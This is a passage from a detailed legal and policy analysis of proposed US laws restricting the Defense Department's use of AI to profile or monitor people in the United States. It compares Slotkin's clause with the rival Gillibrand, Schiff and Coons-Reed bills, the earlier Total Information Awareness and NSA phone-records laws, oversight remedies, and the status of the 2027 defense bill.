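Moving the work to another agency would not be hard, because some of it is already there. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) authorized real-time monitoring of posts about itself, including "negative mentions", to protect its staff and buildings. Crow's Nest's *In August 2025, ICE authorized 2 units…* (2026) summarizes the agency records, which The Christian Science Monitor and a Berkeley investigations lab reviewed. The monitoring is roughly the same as the Tulsa scan and has the same safety purpose, but the clause does not bind ICE's department. If the Guard and ICE were guarding the same courthouse,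 the Guard could ask ICE for the results.

Slotkin's bill could have closed part of this gap by forbidding the department to help another agency do what the department may not do itself. It has no rule on shared data, though Senator Schiff's rival bill does. A complete ban on sharing would go too far, since the Army should be able to tell the FBI about Hall's threat within minutes. A narrower rule could let the Army pass on a specific threat but not the 60,000 posts or a day of drone video.

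Without such a rule, the people who work most closely together could avoid the clause most easily. In the summer of 2025, soldiers accompanied about three quarters of ICE's enforcement operations in and around Los Angeles. At least on the strong reading, the clause would have barred a soldier on one of these operations from using a military AI system to identify someone filming him, but he could have asked the ICE agent next to him who it was.

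## Two earlier attempts by Congress to stop bulk surveillance

Congress has twice tried to stop parts of the Defense Department from searching the records of people they had no reason to suspect. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining program, and in 2015 it banned the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Both laws were longer and more precise than Slotkin's surveillance clause, and both allowed more than most people realized at the time.

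### Total Information Awareness

After the September 11 attacks, John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, proposed finding terrorists through their traces in ordinary records, such as plane tickets, car rentals and credit card purchases. In January 2002 he became head of a new office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* lists 16 research projects under him, with a requested budget of $137.5 million for 2003. One would make separate databases searchable together, another would find links among people, places and organizations, and a third would recognize people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked. Total Information Awareness would combine these tools into one system.

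The researchers doubted that it would work well. In their example, a search of one million entries that included 5,000 terrorists would require investigators to check 300,000 leads to catch 1,500 of the terrorists.

Newspapers took up the program in late 2002, and many noted that a jury had convicted Poindexter over the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Senator Ron Wyden then wrote limits on the program, which Congress passed in February 2003. The Pentagon, the attorney general and the CIA director had 90 days to send Congress a detailed report on the program, or its research funding would stop unless the president certified that this would endanger national security. No agency could deploy any part of the system, or transfer it to another agency, until Congress passed a law authorizing and funding that step. Wyden's original draft, in the U.S. Senate's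 *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), made exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-U.S. persons.

The rule on transfers mattered because the Pentagon did not plan to run the finished system. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, testified in March 2003 that civilian agencies should operate it. Slotkin's surveillance clause would not have stopped that plan, because it bans only the department's own use of AI. Under her clause, the Pentagon could have built the system, tested it on invented people and given it to the FBI.

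The Pentagon changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name before delivering its report, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), on May 20. In July the press revealed that Poindexter's office was also studying a market in which analysts would bet on future terrorist attacks, and he soon resigned. The Senate had voted to end the program's funding, while the House wanted only to limit the program to data on people who were not U.S. citizens, according to Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003). Negotiators chose the Senate's version that September, and Wyden said "the lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

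The ban, Section 8131 of the 2004 defense appropriations act, denied the program money from "this or any other Act". It also covered any successor in any federal agency and the separate components DARPA had developed. But the text in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against "non-United States citizens". Wyden's earlier limit had protected all U.S. persons, but the new wording left out lawful permanent residents.

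The exempted tools were largely those of the old program. Journalist Shane Harris reported in Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) that a research unit at NSA headquarters had taken over the experimental network and renamed it. Schneier's *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (2006) gives the new names of two main components, Basketball and Topsail. Work often continued under the same contracts, according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*. But the NSA unit ended some of the research, including a multimillion-dollar effort to protect privacy and the development of audit trails that would have permanently recorded any misuse.

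Congress itself had authorized the tools, though people often tell this story as one of spies defying Congress. In their public explanation, the negotiators said that intelligence agencies could keep using tools of this kind, and Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out that same week that similar research would continue. Only people with access to the annex could tell how much of Poindexter's program had survived.

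It is also unclear whether anyone used the tools on Americans. Harris's sources said some crashed when NSA researchers tried them on the agency's own data. Poindexter's former deputy, Robert Popp, thought the NSA's domestic eavesdropping program could plausibly use such tools, but didn't know whether it did. The Pentagon office behind Talon, the database that had included a Quaker meeting, was also on the network. The limit on deployment may have held, but without audit trails, even an inspector with a clearance would have had trouble confirming that.

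### The phone records program

When Congress ended Poindexter's funding, the NSA had been secretly collecting Americans' phone records for almost two years on President Bush's orders. In May 2006 the government moved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records only if they were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered phone companies to send the NSA a daily record of the numbers, times and lengths of essentially all their customers' calls, but not what anyone said.

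Hardly any of those calls had anything to do with terrorism. As Judge Claire Eagan explained in 2013, the court reasoned that terrorists use phones and that the NSA could not find their unknown contacts without a complete set of records to search. The court therefore considered the whole collection relevant because some small part of it would be. This interpretation of "relevant" excluded almost nothing, and the public did not know that the court had adopted it.

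The court did restrict searches. An analyst could start one only from a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist group, a clearer test than the clause's "individualized, articulable legal basis". In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule since 2006. A computer compared each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the test. NSA officials had apparently assumed that the rule covered only the stored archive, not newly arriving records. The agency said that no one there had understood the whole system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

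This episode is probably the best available guide to how the surveillance clause could fail. The NSA had a written rule, lawyers who knew it, and a court that reviewed the program every few months. It still ran an automated scan that the rule did not allow, because people disagreed about which step the rule covered. The clause would raise similar questions about when "profiling" begins, and no court would review the answers.

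Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders, addressed to a Verizon subsidiary, in June 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of the subsidiary, sued. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Judge Gerard Lynch pointed out that the statute required records to be relevant to an investigation, which implies a particular one, but the government was building an archive for investigations it had not yet begun.

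The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Lynch rejected this argument because many members had not known about the program and the public could not have known. The same reasoning would apply if the government argued that Congress had approved a secret AI program by renewing the law behind it.

### What the USA FREEDOM Act allowed

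Congress responded to the Second Circuit's ruling within a month by passing the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2, 2015. The Act left the phone records with the companies and made the government request them using a "specific selection term". For ongoing collection of call records, the term had to specifically identify a person, an account or a personal device. The government also needed the surveillance court's approval and reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to international terrorism. The definition was looser for other business records, but the term still could not be a whole city, a zip code or a phone company.

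The government could then collect records in two steps, or "hops". Suppose a suspect's phone had been in touch with 100 others. The first hop gave the NSA the records of those contacts, and the second gave it the records of the 100 phones' own calls. If one of the 100 belonged to a busy pizza restaurant, the NSA would also get the records of customers' calls to the restaurant.

Intelligence officials published these totals:

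| Year | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 42 | 151,230,968 |
| 2017 | 40 | 534,396,285 |
| 2018 | 11 | 434,238,543 |

The 2018 figure works out to about 39 million records per target. The totals include many duplicates, since two companies may each report the same call, and they are far smaller than what the NSA could have collected before. Still, it is hard to call a program that collected 434 million records targeted. Congress had openly allowed the second hop, so the agencies could get these records without a clever reading of "specific selection term."

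The program ended mainly because it worked badly. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received since 2015, because technical problems had led it to receive some records it had no right to have. The agency shut the program down in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found that the program had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have.

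### Funding cutoffs, search terms and the clause's test

The U.S. Senate text of the surveillance clause uses neither of these tools, since it does not cut off money or require a search to begin with a named person.

A funding cutoff carries the most serious penalty. An official who spends money in a way Congress has forbidden breaks the Antideficiency Act, which requires the agency to report the violation to Congress and allows up to two years in prison for willful violations. In practice, a violation may not lead to charges. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2014 that the Pentagon had broken the act by transferring five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo without giving Congress the required notice, but prosecutors charged no one.

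A funding cutoff works best against a program with its own name, office and budget, as Poindexter's had. But an analyst who asks a chatbot on GenAI.mil to profile a neighborhood uses software the department has already bought for other reasons, so no auditor would find a payment for the profiling. Congress could deny funds for any AI profiling "without an individualized, articulable legal basis", but officials would then have to interpret the same undefined phrase in a spending law.

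A search-term rule is easier to check because an inspector can see whether a request names a person, and a lawyer would have trouble arguing that a term like "Ohio" does. Congress could require every AI profile of someone in the United States to begin with a term that identifies that person. As the call records showed, this rule would not limit how much a model returned, but it could stop searches for a trait. It would forbid scanning all the posts about a courthouse for threats. It would also forbid some network defense, so it would need exceptions.

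The clause covers more than either of the older laws. It applies to any AI system and any source of data, so the department could not avoid the ban by renaming a project and moving it to the NSA. "Individualized" is also a stricter standard than "relevant", because a million records can be relevant together, but it is difficult to call one reason individualized to a million people. Yet "relevant" also looked like a real limit until a court interpreted it broadly in secret. The government eventually released that court's opinions, but the department's lawyers could decide what "individualized" means in a memo that nobody outside the executive branch reads.

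The 2015 act also required the government to publish yearly counts and to release significant opinions of the surveillance court, in full, redacted or summarized. The public learned from the counts that 11 targets had led to 434 million records even after bulk collection ended. A count of the people in the United States whom the department had profiled with AI would be a useful addition to the clause, whichever other tools Congress chose.

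### One breach, from discovery to remedy

Suppose Congress has enacted the clause as written. An Army counterintelligence unit in San Antonio uses a model to profile the 600 subscribers to a newsletter from Fair Ports, a fictional group that campaigns against arms shipments through Texas harbors. The file lists "counterintelligence mission" as the legal basis for all 600. Sergeant Ruth Alvarez finds the file while looking for something else.

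Department rules require intelligence staff to report activities that may be illegal, so Alvarez tells her unit's intelligence oversight officer. The report goes to a senior oversight official in the Pentagon and, if it is serious enough, to a board that advises the president. This is the quickest route to a remedy, since a commander who agrees with her can have the profiles deleted that afternoon. But the Army's lawyers will have to decide what "individualized" means, and if they adopt the weak reading, the unit has broken no rule. If base security had made the profiles instead of an intelligence unit, this system might not have applied.

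Alvarez could also go to the department's inspector general, who can demand documents and interview the unit but can only recommend changes. The secretary of defense can stop an investigation that involves intelligence or counterintelligence if he decides national security requires it, though he must tell Congress why. The inspector general's independence is also in doubt. President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not give them their jobs back.

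A separate law lets her send Congress a classified complaint about a serious violation of law. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the law's definition. He released it weeks later, under heavy pressure from Congress. A complaint about newsletter subscribers would probably attract much less pressure.

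The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might once have taken up the Fair Ports file. Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) lists the board's 2014 report on the phone records program among its influential reports. In it, a majority of the board concluded that the program was illegal and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It has had one, Beth Williams, a Republican, since January 2025, when Trump removed its Democrats. Without a quorum it cannot open new projects, as The Record reported, though staff may continue work the board approved earlier. In April 2026 the staff published a report that praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and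 Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials, in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In a later report, described in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, the staff did criticize the FBI, finding that its way of ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor.

Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton, who had criticized the NSA in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that their firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). A D.C. Circuit panel suspended his order on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg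 Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, ruling 6–3 that presidents may fire the leaders of independent executive agencies even if a statute protects them from removal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The privacy board's members can argue that the ruling doesn't cover them, because the commission enforces the law while the board only studies and advises. In mid-November, the Brennan Center was still urging the appeals court to protect the board, and James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies. Even if the members win, the board might lack a quorum, because Felten's term has probably run out and LeBlanc and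 Williams alone would be one member short.

A full board might not be able to help the subscribers either, because its task is to review the government's counterterrorism work and the Army calls the Fair Ports file counterintelligence. Walton explained the board's task in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

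Congress has more power than any of these bodies. Its committees can subpoena the file, question the secretary and cut the unit's budget. The law also requires the president to ensure that illegal intelligence activities are reported promptly to the intelligence committees, but an administration that considers the profiles legal has nothing to report. Members who do find out often can't tell the public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but the program was classified, and most people learned of it only when Snowden leaked the order three months later.

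The last possibility is **a lawsuit**. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because their work involved talking to foreigners whom the government was likely to target. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they could not show that interception of their messages was "certainly impending". Some had paid for flights to talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, writing that the harm was about as likely as most future events that common sense tells people to expect. His view is more realistic, but the majority's rule, like the one in *Laird v. Tatum*, prevents nearly everyone who only suspects government surveillance from suing over it.

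The ACLU got past this problem in its phone records case because the leaked order covered its own phone company. A Fair Ports subscriber would need similar proof. Suppose Leonard Voss, a crane mechanic, loses a job at an Army depot, and a letter to a member of Congress reveals that his profile was the reason. He can now prove an injury. The clause gives him no right to sue, but Section 215 didn't give the ACLU one either. The Second Circuit let the ACLU sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law for challenging agency actions.

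The government could still argue that the case would expose state secrets. In 2021, the Fourth Circuit dismissed a challenge to the NSA's internet surveillance on that ground, although the plaintiff, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had produced evidence that the agency was copying its communications. If Voss overcame that argument too, a judge could order the Army to delete his profile and stop using it. He might recover lost wages under the Privacy Act if he proved that the Army broke that law intentionally. The other 599 subscribers would probably never learn that they had profiles.

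## The rival Senate bills and the 2027 defense bill

Within three months of Slotkin's bill, other Democratic senators introduced three more bills on the Pentagon's use of AI. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 2. On June 8, Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). All three bills cover weapons as well as surveillance and take their definition of AI from the same 2020 law as Slotkin's.

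None of the bills had much chance of passing alone. Their sponsors' best hope was to add them to the annual defense bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee was drafting that month. Reed is the committee's top Democrat, so his wording probably had an advantage.

| | Slotkin (S. 4113) | Gillibrand (S. 4656) | Schiff (S. 4697) | Coons and Reed (S. 4707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People it protects | Anyone in the U.S. | U.S. persons who are in the U.S. | Varies: anyone in the U.S. for location, anyone anywhere for traits such as religion | Anyone "reasonably believed" to be in the U.S. |
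| Legal test | Individualized, articulable legal basis | Express authority in federal law and a documented reason | For location, an individualized court order or a warrant | A warrant based on probable cause of a crime |
| Purchased data | Same rule as other data | Same rule, plus a ban on using it mainly to evade legal protections | No use of AI to obtain it from brokers | Same rule as other data |
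| Exceptions | None | Network defense, specific threats, consent | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons | Anything another statute provides; activities that follow applicable law |
| Sharing with other agencies | No rule | No rule | The other agency must follow the same limits | No rule |
| Reports to Congress | None on surveillance | Notice 15 days before each new category of use; yearly briefing | Every six months | Yearly until 2037 |

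### Gillibrand's list of banned purposes

Slotkin's surveillance clause depends on four undefined verbs, such as "profiling". Gillibrand's bill is more specific. It would bar the department from using AI to collect, search, analyze or share information about a U.S. person in the United States for any of six purposes: matching the person's records across datasets, tracking their movements, mapping their contacts, giving them a threat score, keeping a dossier on them, or selecting them for investigation.

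This list clarifies some points that Slotkin's wording leaves unclear. If a model assesses 100,000 people and returns 40 names, officials could claim under Slotkin's clause that they had profiled only the 40. Gillibrand's bill bans any "predictive assessment" of a person, so all 100,000 assessments would count. Its rule on dossiers covers any "record organized primarily around an identified or identifiable individual", so the department could not avoid the rule by filing a phone's movements under an advertising ID instead of a name.

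But the bill protects only U.S. persons who are in the country. It would not protect an American in Berlin or a French tourist in Chicago, though Slotkin's clause would protect the tourist.

The department could still do this work if it were "expressly authorized by Federal law and supported by a lawful and documented predicate". A predicate is the set of facts that justifies opening an investigation. This test is better than Slotkin's because an official would have to write the reason down, and because a general duty to protect a base might not count as express authority.

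However, the bill puts this permission inside the last of the six purposes, which makes its scope unclear. Suppose Navy investigators suspect that Paul Renner's company has billed the Navy for welds it never made. If the permission covers only the last purpose, they could use AI to pick Renner out as a suspect but not to map his contacts, even with a judge's warrant. Nobody would deliberately design a rule like that, so a court would probably apply the permission to all six purposes. Moving it to its own line would remove the doubt.

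Gillibrand also includes narrow exceptions that Slotkin's clause lacks. The department could use AI to defend its networks or to study people who give informed consent. It could also use AI to protect its forces or for counterintelligence, if the aim is to "identify, assess, or warn of" a threat that is specific, credible and articulable.

The threat exception probably allows the scan in the Tulsa example, in which soldiers used a model to search local posts for threats. A critic could argue that the exception requires a specific threat before the scan begins, but nobody needs to identify a threat they already know about. The exception would not allow a file on Dana Kim, who only organized a protest, because her post contained no threat. However, the bill doesn't require the soldiers to delete the other posts.

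A separate limit would bar the department from using AI on public, purchased or leaked data for the "primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections for U.S. persons. This limit would rarely matter. The DIA maintains that no warrant rule applies to the phone locations it buys, so in its view there is no protection to circumvent. The main ban would restrict more because it covers information from any source.

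The bill also requires more supervision than Slotkin's. An official at the level of under secretary or higher would have to approve this kind of analysis in writing before the department put it into operation, and make sure that the system kept logs good enough for an investigation. The secretary would notify the armed services committees 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. But one approval and one notice cover a whole category of use, so Congress would hear about the department's first use of AI to map Americans' contacts but might hear nothing specific about later uses.

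### Schiff's broad ban and the exceptions at the end

Schiff's bill has the widest surveillance ban of the four. It covers AI that anyone uses on the department's behalf or shares with it, including a contractor's software. It also bans certain results even if no one intended them. The department could not use AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking the past, present or future location of anyone in the United States, unless it had a warrant or an individualized court order, or the law required the tracking. An official who bought a year of phone locations and asked a model to reconstruct one man's movements would need a judge's approval first.

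Parts of the ban go too far. It has no exception for emergencies, so a military rescue team would have to go to court before using AI to estimate where a missing hiker's phone was. The bill also forbids using AI to infer anyone's religion, ethnicity or political identity, including people outside the United States, so an intelligence analyst studying an Iraqi militia could not use a model to work out which of its commanders were Sunni.

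In other places the ban is narrower than it first appears. One paragraph covers buying Americans' personal data from brokers but, like the rest of the list, restricts only what the department does *with AI*. The DIA could probably go on buying phone records in bulk, because an official who signs a contract and wires the money has not used AI to obtain them. The ban on following protesters and other people who exercise their rights also applies only if the department acts "solely" on that basis. Slotkin's second sentence has the same weakness.

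The rules on sharing are the best part of Schiff's bill. If the department gave another agency something its AI had produced, that agency would have to follow the same limits. In the earlier Ohio example, Slotkin's clause would let the FBI freely use the profiles that an Air Force analyst emailed to it, but Schiff's bill would not. It is less clear whether the sharing rules cover raw drone video, because they seem to apply only to material derived from AI or from restricted personal data.

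The bill also covers the department's part in joint task forces, whichever agency leads them. A soldier who asked an immigration agent on the same task force to use face recognition to identify a bystander would probably be breaking the rule, since the agent would be using AI on the department's behalf.

Yet the exceptions in section 10 could cancel nearly all of this. They exempt several kinds of system from the surveillance section, including "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". That could cover an AI agent that searches databases and writes profiles, since it works largely on its own and isn't a weapon. Another exception covers unarmed platforms, which would include the drone that watched the Tulsa protest.

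These exceptions probably came from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which has a very similar list. They make sense there, because a system like a robotic floor cleaner doesn't need a weapons review. In Schiff's bill, the same words exempt much of the activity that the surveillance section addresses.

A court might refuse to read the exceptions literally. The surveillance section explicitly covers logistics and intelligence analysis, which rarely involve weapons, and a rule on data brokers that applied only to missiles and armed drones would be absurd. But the plain text would support the government, which could also point out that the bill's review of existing systems checks only weapon systems for compliance with the surveillance section. Schiff could fix this by deleting "and 7" from the exceptions. Two of the section's cross-references also need fixing because they point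 to paragraphs that don't exist.

### Coons and Reed's warrant requirement

Coons and Reed would put their ban into Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the permanent law on the armed forces. Like Slotkin's clause, it would restrict the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people, but it sets a much stricter test. The secretary of defense would need "a warrant obtained based on probable cause of a crime". The secretary also could not use AI to collect, search or analyze information about people in ways the Constitution does not permit. As in Slotkin's clause, the ban would apply regardless of where the data came from.

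Without any exceptions, this ban would be extremely strict. A court order under FISA would not satisfy it, because such an order does not rest on probable cause of a crime. The department could not use AI on a suspected Russian spy even after the FISA court had approved the surveillance. Nor could it use AI for a background check that the person had agreed to, because consent isn't a warrant. It is also unclear whether a judge could issue a warrant for reading public posts, since warrants are for searches and reading public posts ordinarily isn't a search.

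Coons and Reed therefore wrote two exceptions. The list of bans opens with "Except as may be provided in another statute", which would cover the FISA order. The surveillance ban ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

Read literally, the closing exception leaves almost nothing of the ban. The ban does not apply when the department has a warrant, and the exception applies when it has no warrant but is following the law. The ban then covers only cases in which the department has no warrant and is also breaking some other law, which are already illegal.

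| Use of AI without a warrant | Does another law forbid it? | Does the ban forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working out who owns the phones near a warehouse, from bought data | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mapping the contacts of people in messages collected under Section 702 | Arguably not | Arguably not |
| Sorting phone calls that the Army intercepted illegally | Yes | Yes |
| Helping an investigator follow his ex-wife | Yes | Yes |

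The answers in the two columns match because the exception makes the ban depend on other laws. If Congress repealed a privacy statute, the ban would cover less. Pentagon contracts that allow "any lawful use" work the same way.

The best of the narrower readings of the exception would preserve much of the ban. On that reading, an activity is "in accordance with applicable provisions of law" only if some law regulates it. No general federal statute regulates running AI on purchased phone records, so the department would have no applicable provision to follow and would need a warrant. This seems close to what the sponsors wanted. Their summary, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes a ban on "warrantless" monitoring and does not mention the closing exception.

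The problem with this reading is that the opening exception already protects whatever another statute provides. The closing exception should add something, and the main legal rules left are executive ones, such as Executive Order 12333 and DoD Manual 5240.01. If those rules count as "provisions of law", the department could satisfy the exception by following its own manual, which it can rewrite. If they don't count, the closing exception mostly repeats the opening one. Courts try to avoid readings that make a provision redundant, although Congress does repeat itself.

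The exception has a purpose only if it applies to the warrant requirement. Someone defending the ban could also argue that it applies only to the nearest words, about unconstitutional collection and analysis, which would leave the warrant requirement intact. But under that reading the exception would never apply, because the Constitution is itself an applicable provision of law and nothing unconstitutional could qualify.

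One could also argue that the new ban is itself one of the laws an activity must follow to qualify for the exception. Only activities with a warrant would then qualify, and they don't need the exception. A court would be unlikely to accept an argument that makes the exception meaningless.

A court might preserve part of the ban, but the department's lawyers would interpret it first, and the literal reading is simple and favors the department. The warrant requirement would probably stop very little that is legal today. Even on its weak reading, Slotkin's clause is stronger, because it requires an official to name a legal basis that concerns the particular person. Coons and Reed also left out her sentence on First Amendment activity.

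Coons may not see the exception for legal surveillance as a flaw. In the press release *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards around use* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), he objected to the government threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts". If the surveillance that worries him is already illegal, the exception would not permit it. But Anthropic's complaint was largely about surveillance that current law allows, which the ban would do little to stop.

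Some parts of the bill are better. It protects people "reasonably believed" to be in the United States, which allows for honest mistakes about where someone is. Slotkin's clause does not allow for them. The bill's list of exempt systems is much like Schiff's, but the Senate text does not apply it to the surveillance ban. The list does apply to the privacy assessments, so software that analyzes personal records might escape those.

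Coons and Reed could have avoided most of the trouble by adding exceptions for consent, emergencies and orders from the surveillance court. Those would have covered the obvious cases, and the warrant requirement would still have applied to bought data.

### What the Senate committee chose

Slotkin expected the committee's draft to include her text. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the committee, reported its defense bill to the full Senate on June 15, a week after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The table of contents in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the committee used Coons and Reed's framework. Section 1647 has the same heading as the main section of their bill, "Policy and guidance related to autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities acquisition".

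The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee mostly followed Coons and Reed but was less specific about surveillance. Less specific wording could restrict the department more than Coons and Reed's ban if it left out the closing exception, which weakens their ban the most. If it kept the exception but dropped the warrant requirement, it would add nothing to current law.

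The committee also seems to have borrowed from Gillibrand, though not on surveillance. Her bill would make AI companies report stolen models, tampering and alarming behavior by their models. Section 1634 of the committee's bill would do much the same, and some of its lists match hers almost exactly. The section applies to contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if the company that develops or controls the model has spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. The company would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress.

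This section requires the vendor to report on the model, but not on how the Pentagon uses it. Congress could learn within ten days that a spy had stolen a model the Pentagon uses, but the section would not require a report if an analyst used the same model to profile a church.

Elsewhere in the defense bill, the committee encourages wider use of AI. Section 1641 concerns "an ecosystem for use of artificial intelligence agents at scale and speed", and Section 1646 would add alternative models to the department's generative AI platform. A clear rule on profiling would become more important if the department used more agents.

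Section 1005 is titled "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security". It is probably about money, because it comes at the end of a group of sections on budgets and audits, though a rule with that title could stop soldiers from analyzing protest videos for immigration agents.

Section 355 of the committee's bill also limits the Air Force secretary's travel money until he provides a briefing about a laboratory project. A similar limit would work well for overseeing AI surveillance. AI profiling has no budget of its own to cut, but the defense secretary's travel budget is easy to identify. Congress could withhold part of it until he reported how many people in the United States the department had profiled with AI. This would give him a reason to count them, though it would not stop the profiling.

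### The House bill and the stalled Senate vote

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 8800, on June 4. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes politically charged debates beforehand, including one about the Iran war. The House passed the bill on July 22. The vote was 216–212, largely along party lines, and the bill authorized a record $1.15 trillion (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

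House Republicans presented the 2027 defense bill as being about military strength. In *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson said it would keep America's fighting force the "most lethal" in the world. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* offers fact sheets on subjects including technology, the border, China and "the Warrior Ethos", but none on surveillance or privacy. House leaders therefore don't seem to have treated limits on domestic surveillance as a selling point, and the Senate's negotiators would probably have to press for them.

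A Senate vote on July 14 to take up the committee's bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes such a motion normally needs. This hurt Slotkin's chances in particular, because a floor debate would have let her offer her clause as an amendment, or ask for a vote to delete the exception if the committee had kept it.

Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were poor at the time of the vote. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements and frustrations. Senators' anger at the Pentagon did not necessarily help the surveillance ban, because they had many other complaints competing for a place in the defense bill.

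Cooper and Burke (2026) still had to use the committee's version of the Senate bill when they compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. When the Senate has only a committee version, the leaders of the two armed services committees usually write a compromise in private, and each chamber then votes on the whole package. This year the leaders are Wicker and Reed in the Senate and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent these four its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) on October 6.

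They can keep, rewrite or drop the surveillance provision without a separate vote on it. Because Reed is one of them, his wording is more likely to survive in some form and less likely to be replaced by Slotkin's.

### Where the provision stands in December

Congress had not finished the defense bill by early December 2026, and the House committee's list of documents includes no compromise text. None of the four surveillance bans is law. The Senate committee's provision is the closest to becoming law, but neither chamber has passed it.

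Outside groups have asked for more than the committee wrote. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026), Wilbanks and Chappell welcomed the Senate's interest in military AI but warned that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final bill so that the department meets its legal obligations as it develops AI. However, the department could meet every legal obligation and still run AI on purchased data about Americans.

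The administration has little reason to fight a ban like Coons and Reed's, because a ban with an exception for lawful activities would require about the same thing as President Trump's June 5 memorandum. The main difference is that a later president could not revoke a statute without Congress. The Pentagon has more reason to oppose Slotkin's clause, at least on the strong reading, because the clause could forbid surveillance that is legal now.

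The effort to renew Section 702 in the same defense bill could weaken the ban. Coons and Reed's opening words exempt whatever "another statute" provides, so if Section 702 were renewed, the NSA would have a strong argument that the ban does not cover messages it collects under that program. If the committee kept those words, Congress could pass the ban and its largest exemption together in the defense bill.

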